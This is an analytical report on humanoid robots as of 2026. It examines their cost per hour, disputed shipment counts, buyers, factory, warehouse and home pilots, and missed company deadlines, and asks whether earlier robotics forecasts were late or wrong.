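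The case for buying a humanoid robot depends heavily on its price and how long it lasts. A $30,000 robot that works two shifts a day for three years runs for about 12,000 hours, so it costs $2.50 an hour. If it works at 40% of a person's speed, it costs $6.25 to do what a person does in an hour, before electricity, repairs and supervision. A million-dollar robot would cost about $208 for the same work. If the $30,000 robot wears out after 2,000 hours, the figure rises from $6.25 to $37.50, which is more than many factory workers earn in an hour.

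According to IDC, Chinese companies made 95% of the humanoids shipped in that half-year, and Chinese customers bought 78%. Chinese manufacturers can now supply everything from chips to complete robots, according to the industry report described in *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026). Buyers elsewhere may not benefit fully from this supply chain, because the United States has moved to ban future sales of Chinese-made robots on security grounds, as The Next Web reports in *Google's new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*.

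### Which changes the forecasters named

Pratt's 2015 essay came closest to forecasting how these robots are trained. It named the two main methods, at least in outline, by listing practice in simulation and learning from people among the ways robots would improve. The 2013 roadmap also set learning by demonstration as a goal for 2023.

None of the forecasters discussed so far predicted that a model trained on web pages would control a robot's arm, or that robot joints would become cheap. Gates and Pratt wrote about falling prices, but only for sensors and computing.

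Shared models, the closest thing yet to the BASIC that Gates said robotics lacked, now also control very different robots. Gemini Robotics 2.5 controls both Apollo, which has five-fingered hands, and a pair of table-mounted arms with two-fingered grippers.

### Counting shipments in early 2026

Five organisations published counts for the first half of 2026, and the highest is more than twice the lowest. ChinaTechNews (2026) reports three of the counts, Koetsier gives IDC's, and Tao and Zhang give the highest.

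| Organisation | Humanoids shipped, January to June 2026 | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | 19,100 | World |
| Counterpoint Research | Over 22,000 | World |
| IDC | Nearly 25,000 | World |
| Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance (China) | Over 30,000 | Chinese makers |
| China Humanoid Robotics and Embodied Intelligence Committee of 100 | Over 40,000 | China |

The research firms roughly agree on the figures for the two biggest makers, both Chinese. TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026), which gives the same total as Smart Analytics Global, puts AgiBot at about 8,400 robots and Unitree at about 5,900. IDC puts AgiBot at over 8,600 and Unitree at roughly 5,000. All other makers together account for about 4,800 robots in TechNode's count and about 11,400 in IDC's. If the two leaders' figures are about right,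 the Committee of 100's total implies at least 26,000 from the rest.

The dispute is therefore about the smaller companies, and it seems to be new. Calculated back from the growth rates, the three research firms' figures for the first half of 2025 range from about 4,700 to 5,500 robots, which is close agreement. Dozens of new makers have since entered the market, and each organisation has to decide which of their products are humanoids. A robot with a torso on wheels, a waist-high robot for schools and a prototype lent to a partner could each be counted or left out.

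廖 (2026), in *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*, notes that the Committee of 100 did not say how it counted, and warns against comparing the committee's figure with an earlier report's 14,400 for the whole of 2025. Even one firm's total depends on what counts as a sale. The same article reports that Unitree built 5,716 humanoids in 2025, shipped 5,511 and booked sales of 5,215, because some customers had not yet accepted delivery.

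Height also affects the count. The IFR's figure of 7,000 humanoids for 2025 includes only those taller than 140 centimetres, which excludes Unitree's popular G1, at about 130 centimetres. UBTECH, another Chinese maker, sold 1,079 full-size humanoids that year.

Any of these totals is a big change from the 2010s. SoftBank made 27,000 Peppers in total, and by IDC's count the industry now ships nearly that many humanoids in six months. Analysts' forecasts have been too low. Morgan Stanley raised its forecast for 2026 shipments in China from 28,000 to 50,000 (Liao, 2026, *China humanoid robot commercialization accelerates, shipments to reach 50,000 in 2026*).

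The longer forecasts deserve the scepticism that the IFR's forecast of a million robots for 2022 should have received. TechNode reports projections of 60,000 shipments in 2026 and 500,000 by 2030, and IDC expects more than 750,000 by 2030. The figures in TechNode would require growth of 70% a year for four years. Brooks calculated that flights of the Falcon 9 rocket had grown by 38% a year for eight years, which he considers very high for any complex technology.

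### Who buys them

Pepper also sold quickly at first, so who buys the new robots is a better guide to lasting demand than how many are sold. By IDC's count, about 69% of the humanoids in early 2026 went to laboratories, classrooms, exhibition stages and government data centres. At the data centres, people presumably steer robots through everyday tasks to record training data. UBTECH lists such centres among its customers, alongside car and logistics companies.

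TechNode reports that more than 70% of shipments went to industrial and commercial uses, which is very different from IDC's breakdown. The two can be partly reconciled, because a robot that a company hires out to dance at a shop opening is both in commercial use and on a stage. IDC's breakdown is the better evidence because it is more specific and TechNode's short report doesn't define its categories.

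IDC's figures also suggest that practical use is growing. Laboratories, schools, stages and data centres took 83.8% of the robots the year before. If that share also held in the first half of 2025, about 760 robots went to other buyers then, including factories, shops, warehouses and tourism. In the first half of 2026, about 7,700 did, roughly ten times as many.

Companies and governments that buy robots to collect data are making an investment. It pays off only if the trained robots later do useful work, and if they don't, the orders will stop. In mid-2026 the American company Apptronik, which makes Apollo, opened a 90,000-square-foot site in Austin to collect such data (Abdullahi, 2026, *Apptronik Debuts New Apollo 2 Humanoid, Launches 90,000-Square-Foot ‘Robot Park’*).

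### Work in factories and warehouses

The most detailed record of a humanoid at work comes from Figure AI. During an 11-month pilot at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, its robots loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts into a fixture for welding and contributed to over 30,000 cars. The company reported 1,250 hours of running time in all.

At three parts per car, the robots completed about 30,000 cycles in 1,250 hours. At the target of 84 seconds per cycle, they could have completed more than 53,000, so for nearly half the time they were either slower than the target or waiting. Some of the waiting was probably because of the production line, since a robot can't load a part before the next car needs it.

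Agility's Digit has worked since June 2024 at a warehouse in Georgia run by the logistics company GXO, and had moved over 100,000 totes there by November 2025. That is about 280 per working day, which a person moving one every 15 seconds would finish in about 70 minutes. Digit shows that a humanoid can do paid work for more than a year, but the amount of work is small.

UBTECH's robots are in trials on several production lines, where they carry, sort, assemble and inspect parts. An executive told the Financial Times in early 2026 that they were 30% to 50% as productive as people, and only at certain tasks. Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* (2026) indicates that people were still faster that August.

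In a trial that Google DeepMind announced on 10 November 2026, Apollo 2 robots worked on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. They took loose metal brackets out of bins and sorted them into containers in the order needed on the line. One AI model tracked the overall job, and Gemini Robotics 2.5 controlled the arms and five-fingered hands. The robots worked autonomously, with a 96% success rate.

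Google DeepMind did not publish the number of attempts, their length or the speed of the line, as 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) notes. If the 96% came from 48 successes in 50 attempts, the true rate could plausibly be from 86% to over 99%. With 1,000 attempts, the range would narrow to about 95% to 97%. A robot that places a bracket every ten seconds would make about 14 mistakes an hour if 96% is the success rate per bracket, and far fewer if it is the rate per full container.

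The trial was still a proof of concept more than two and a half years after Mercedes and Apptronik announced their partnership. An earlier stage took place at Mercedes's Berlin plant, and WardsAuto's *Mercedes uses AI and humanoid robotics in production overhaul* describes Apollo carrying components to the line there.

Brackets are rigid and always the same, so an ordinary robot arm with a camera could probably do this job too. A humanoid is worth its extra cost only if it can then move on to a different job. None of the published results from Mercedes, BMW or GXO shows one robot switching between several kinds of paid work during a shift.

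Some other demonstrations in 2026 resembled tasks from the 2015 contest. Tao and Zhang report that a humanoid at the World Robot Conference in Beijing in August shut a gas valve, cut the power and aimed an extinguisher at a fire without remote control. This was a prepared demonstration on an exhibition stand, but in 2015 the best robots needed human operators to turn a valve. The clearest saving of labour at the conference came from a non-humanoid robot, a magnetic machine that climbs steel tanks. It can grind and inspect a tank in four days, according to its maker, while workers on scaffolding need 15 days to a month.

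### Home robots

In October 2025 the California company 1X began taking orders for NEO, a soft-bodied humanoid that weighs about 30 kilograms. It cost $20,000, or $499 a month, and the first American deliveries were set for 2026. NEO was meant to do simple things by itself, such as opening doors. For chores it had not learned, the owner could book a session in which a 1X employee would steer it with a headset and see the home through the robot's cameras.

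When a Wall Street Journal reporter tried NEO before the launch, a person controlled it the whole time. The robot took about five minutes to put three items in a dishwasher.

Teleoperation can be a sensible way to collect data, and 1X plans for the robot to learn from these sessions. But as a service it makes little economic sense. Paying an operator $15 an hour would use up the whole $499 monthly subscription in 33 hours, or about an hour a day, leaving nothing to pay for the robot.

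Suppose an operator has to steer the robot for a share *t* of its working time, and the robot works at a fraction *s* of a person's speed. The robot needs 1/*s* hours to do one hour of human work, so the operator spends *t*/*s* hours on it. The robot therefore saves labour only if *t* is smaller than *s*. If the robot works at 40% of human speed, an operator who steers it 20% of the time spends half an hour to replace an hour's work. An operator who steers it half of the time spends an hour and a quarter, which is longer than doing the job by hand. A robot that someone steers all the time can save money only by moving the work to a place with lower wages.

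Figure's robot had a 56% success rate in unfamiliar homes, and neither it nor NEO is close to the household helper that Japanese and Korean officials expected by 2013 or 2014.

### Dates missed since 2024

The companies behind the new humanoids have missed dates in much the same way as Jibo's makers did.

| Plan | Due | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla, 2021: a prototype of its humanoid, Optimus | 2022 | One walked on stage that September | Met on time |
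| Tesla, January 2025: several thousand Optimus robots doing useful work | End of 2025 | Elon Musk said in January 2026 that Tesla's factories were not yet using them in a material way | Not met |
| 1X, March 2025: NEO in at least a few hundred homes | End of 2025 | Orders opened in October, for delivery from 2026 | Not met |
| Volvo: Hexagon's AEON robots in production at its plant in Ghent | Mid-2027 | The robots are in training | Not yet due |
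| GXO and Apptronik: up to 1,000 Apollo robots in warehouses | 2030 | Depends on successful trials | Not yet due |

The verdict on 1X is based on the company's own later schedule, and 1X may have tested some robots in homes before the end of 2025. Tesla met its date for a robot that could walk across a stage but missed its date for robots that do useful work. That result might be expected if walking had become the easier problem.

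The newest plans are more cautious. Guyot (2026), in *Après BMW et Mercedes, Volvo fait entrer des robots humanoïdes*, reports that Volvo wants AEON to do some of the repetitive and physically hard work in Ghent. AEON has legs but travels on wheels, much as DRC-HUBO did in 2015. *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (Robotics & Automation News, 2026) describes an agreement with an upper limit of 1,000 robots over four years and no minimum, so a much smaller rollout would still be consistent with the plan.

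### Late or wrong?

The view that the forecasters were merely late has considerable support. They expected robots with arms to leave the laboratory and work among people. Tens of thousands of such robots now ship each year, and the share doing practical work is rising. Brooks himself thinks that new technologies take decades to spread, so an error of ten years would be ordinary.

The opposite view is that a different technology has arrived under the same name. SoftBank and Jibo's makers promised companions, Japanese officials promised carers, and Gates's readers expected something like a personal computer that could do chores. The humanoids of 2026 mostly serve as research equipment, entertainers and subjects for data collection, and the ones in factories move boxes and brackets. They also exist for reasons that most forecasters did not give. Neither Japan's shortage of carers nor a shared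 programming platform produced them. On this view, the arrival of humanoids later than predicted, and for different reasons, does not vindicate the forecasts.

This second argument is right about the reasoning behind the forecasts but goes too far about the robots. If a machine can really learn to sort brackets in a laboratory and then learn to fold towels, it is the general-purpose machine that people had in mind, whatever its makers' motives.

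"Late" also needs a limit, because otherwise no forecast could ever be wrong. A reasonable limit is the length of the original forecast, so a ten-year forecast could be up to ten years late. In 2009 the panel at Japan's economy ministry expected care robots in homes within five years. That forecast is now twelve years overdue, well beyond its limit. The Computing Research Association's ten-year forecast from the same year is seven years overdue, so it has three years left before it reaches the limit. Ford's ten-year forecast of new kinds of service automation passed its date only in 2025, so robots that arrived by 2030 could fairly count as a late version of what he described. These forecasts all keep their current verdicts, because their dates have passed.

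A test to separate the two readings would have to measure work, because shipments can grow for years on sales to laboratories and shows. For workplaces, the test could be whether, by the end of 2030, customers are using the same model of humanoid for at least five different jobs at sites its maker does not run. The robot should also save labour, so if it works at half a person's speed, for example, operators should have to step in less than half the time. And the customers should have ordered more robots after using the first ones for a year, which would rule out most purchases made for publicity.

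The most important question is whether one model can do all five jobs. If it can, the forecasts of general-purpose machines were right about the direction but wrong about the date. If humanoids sell well but each one does a single job that an arm on a cart could do, they are another kind of single-purpose service robot, and those forecasts were wrong.

Home robots need a harder test, because nobody in a home can prepare the surroundings or stand by to help. A company could put its robots in 100 homes chosen by someone else and leave them there for a month, with every remote session logged. If a robot did 99% of its chores correctly without help, a household that asked for five a day would see a failure about once every three weeks.

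No humanoid had passed either test by December 2026. Figure's robots at BMW and Agility's Digit had each done one job for a customer over many months, which meets a small part of the workplace test. UBTECH's robots had tried several jobs, but at no more than half of human productivity and mostly in trials.
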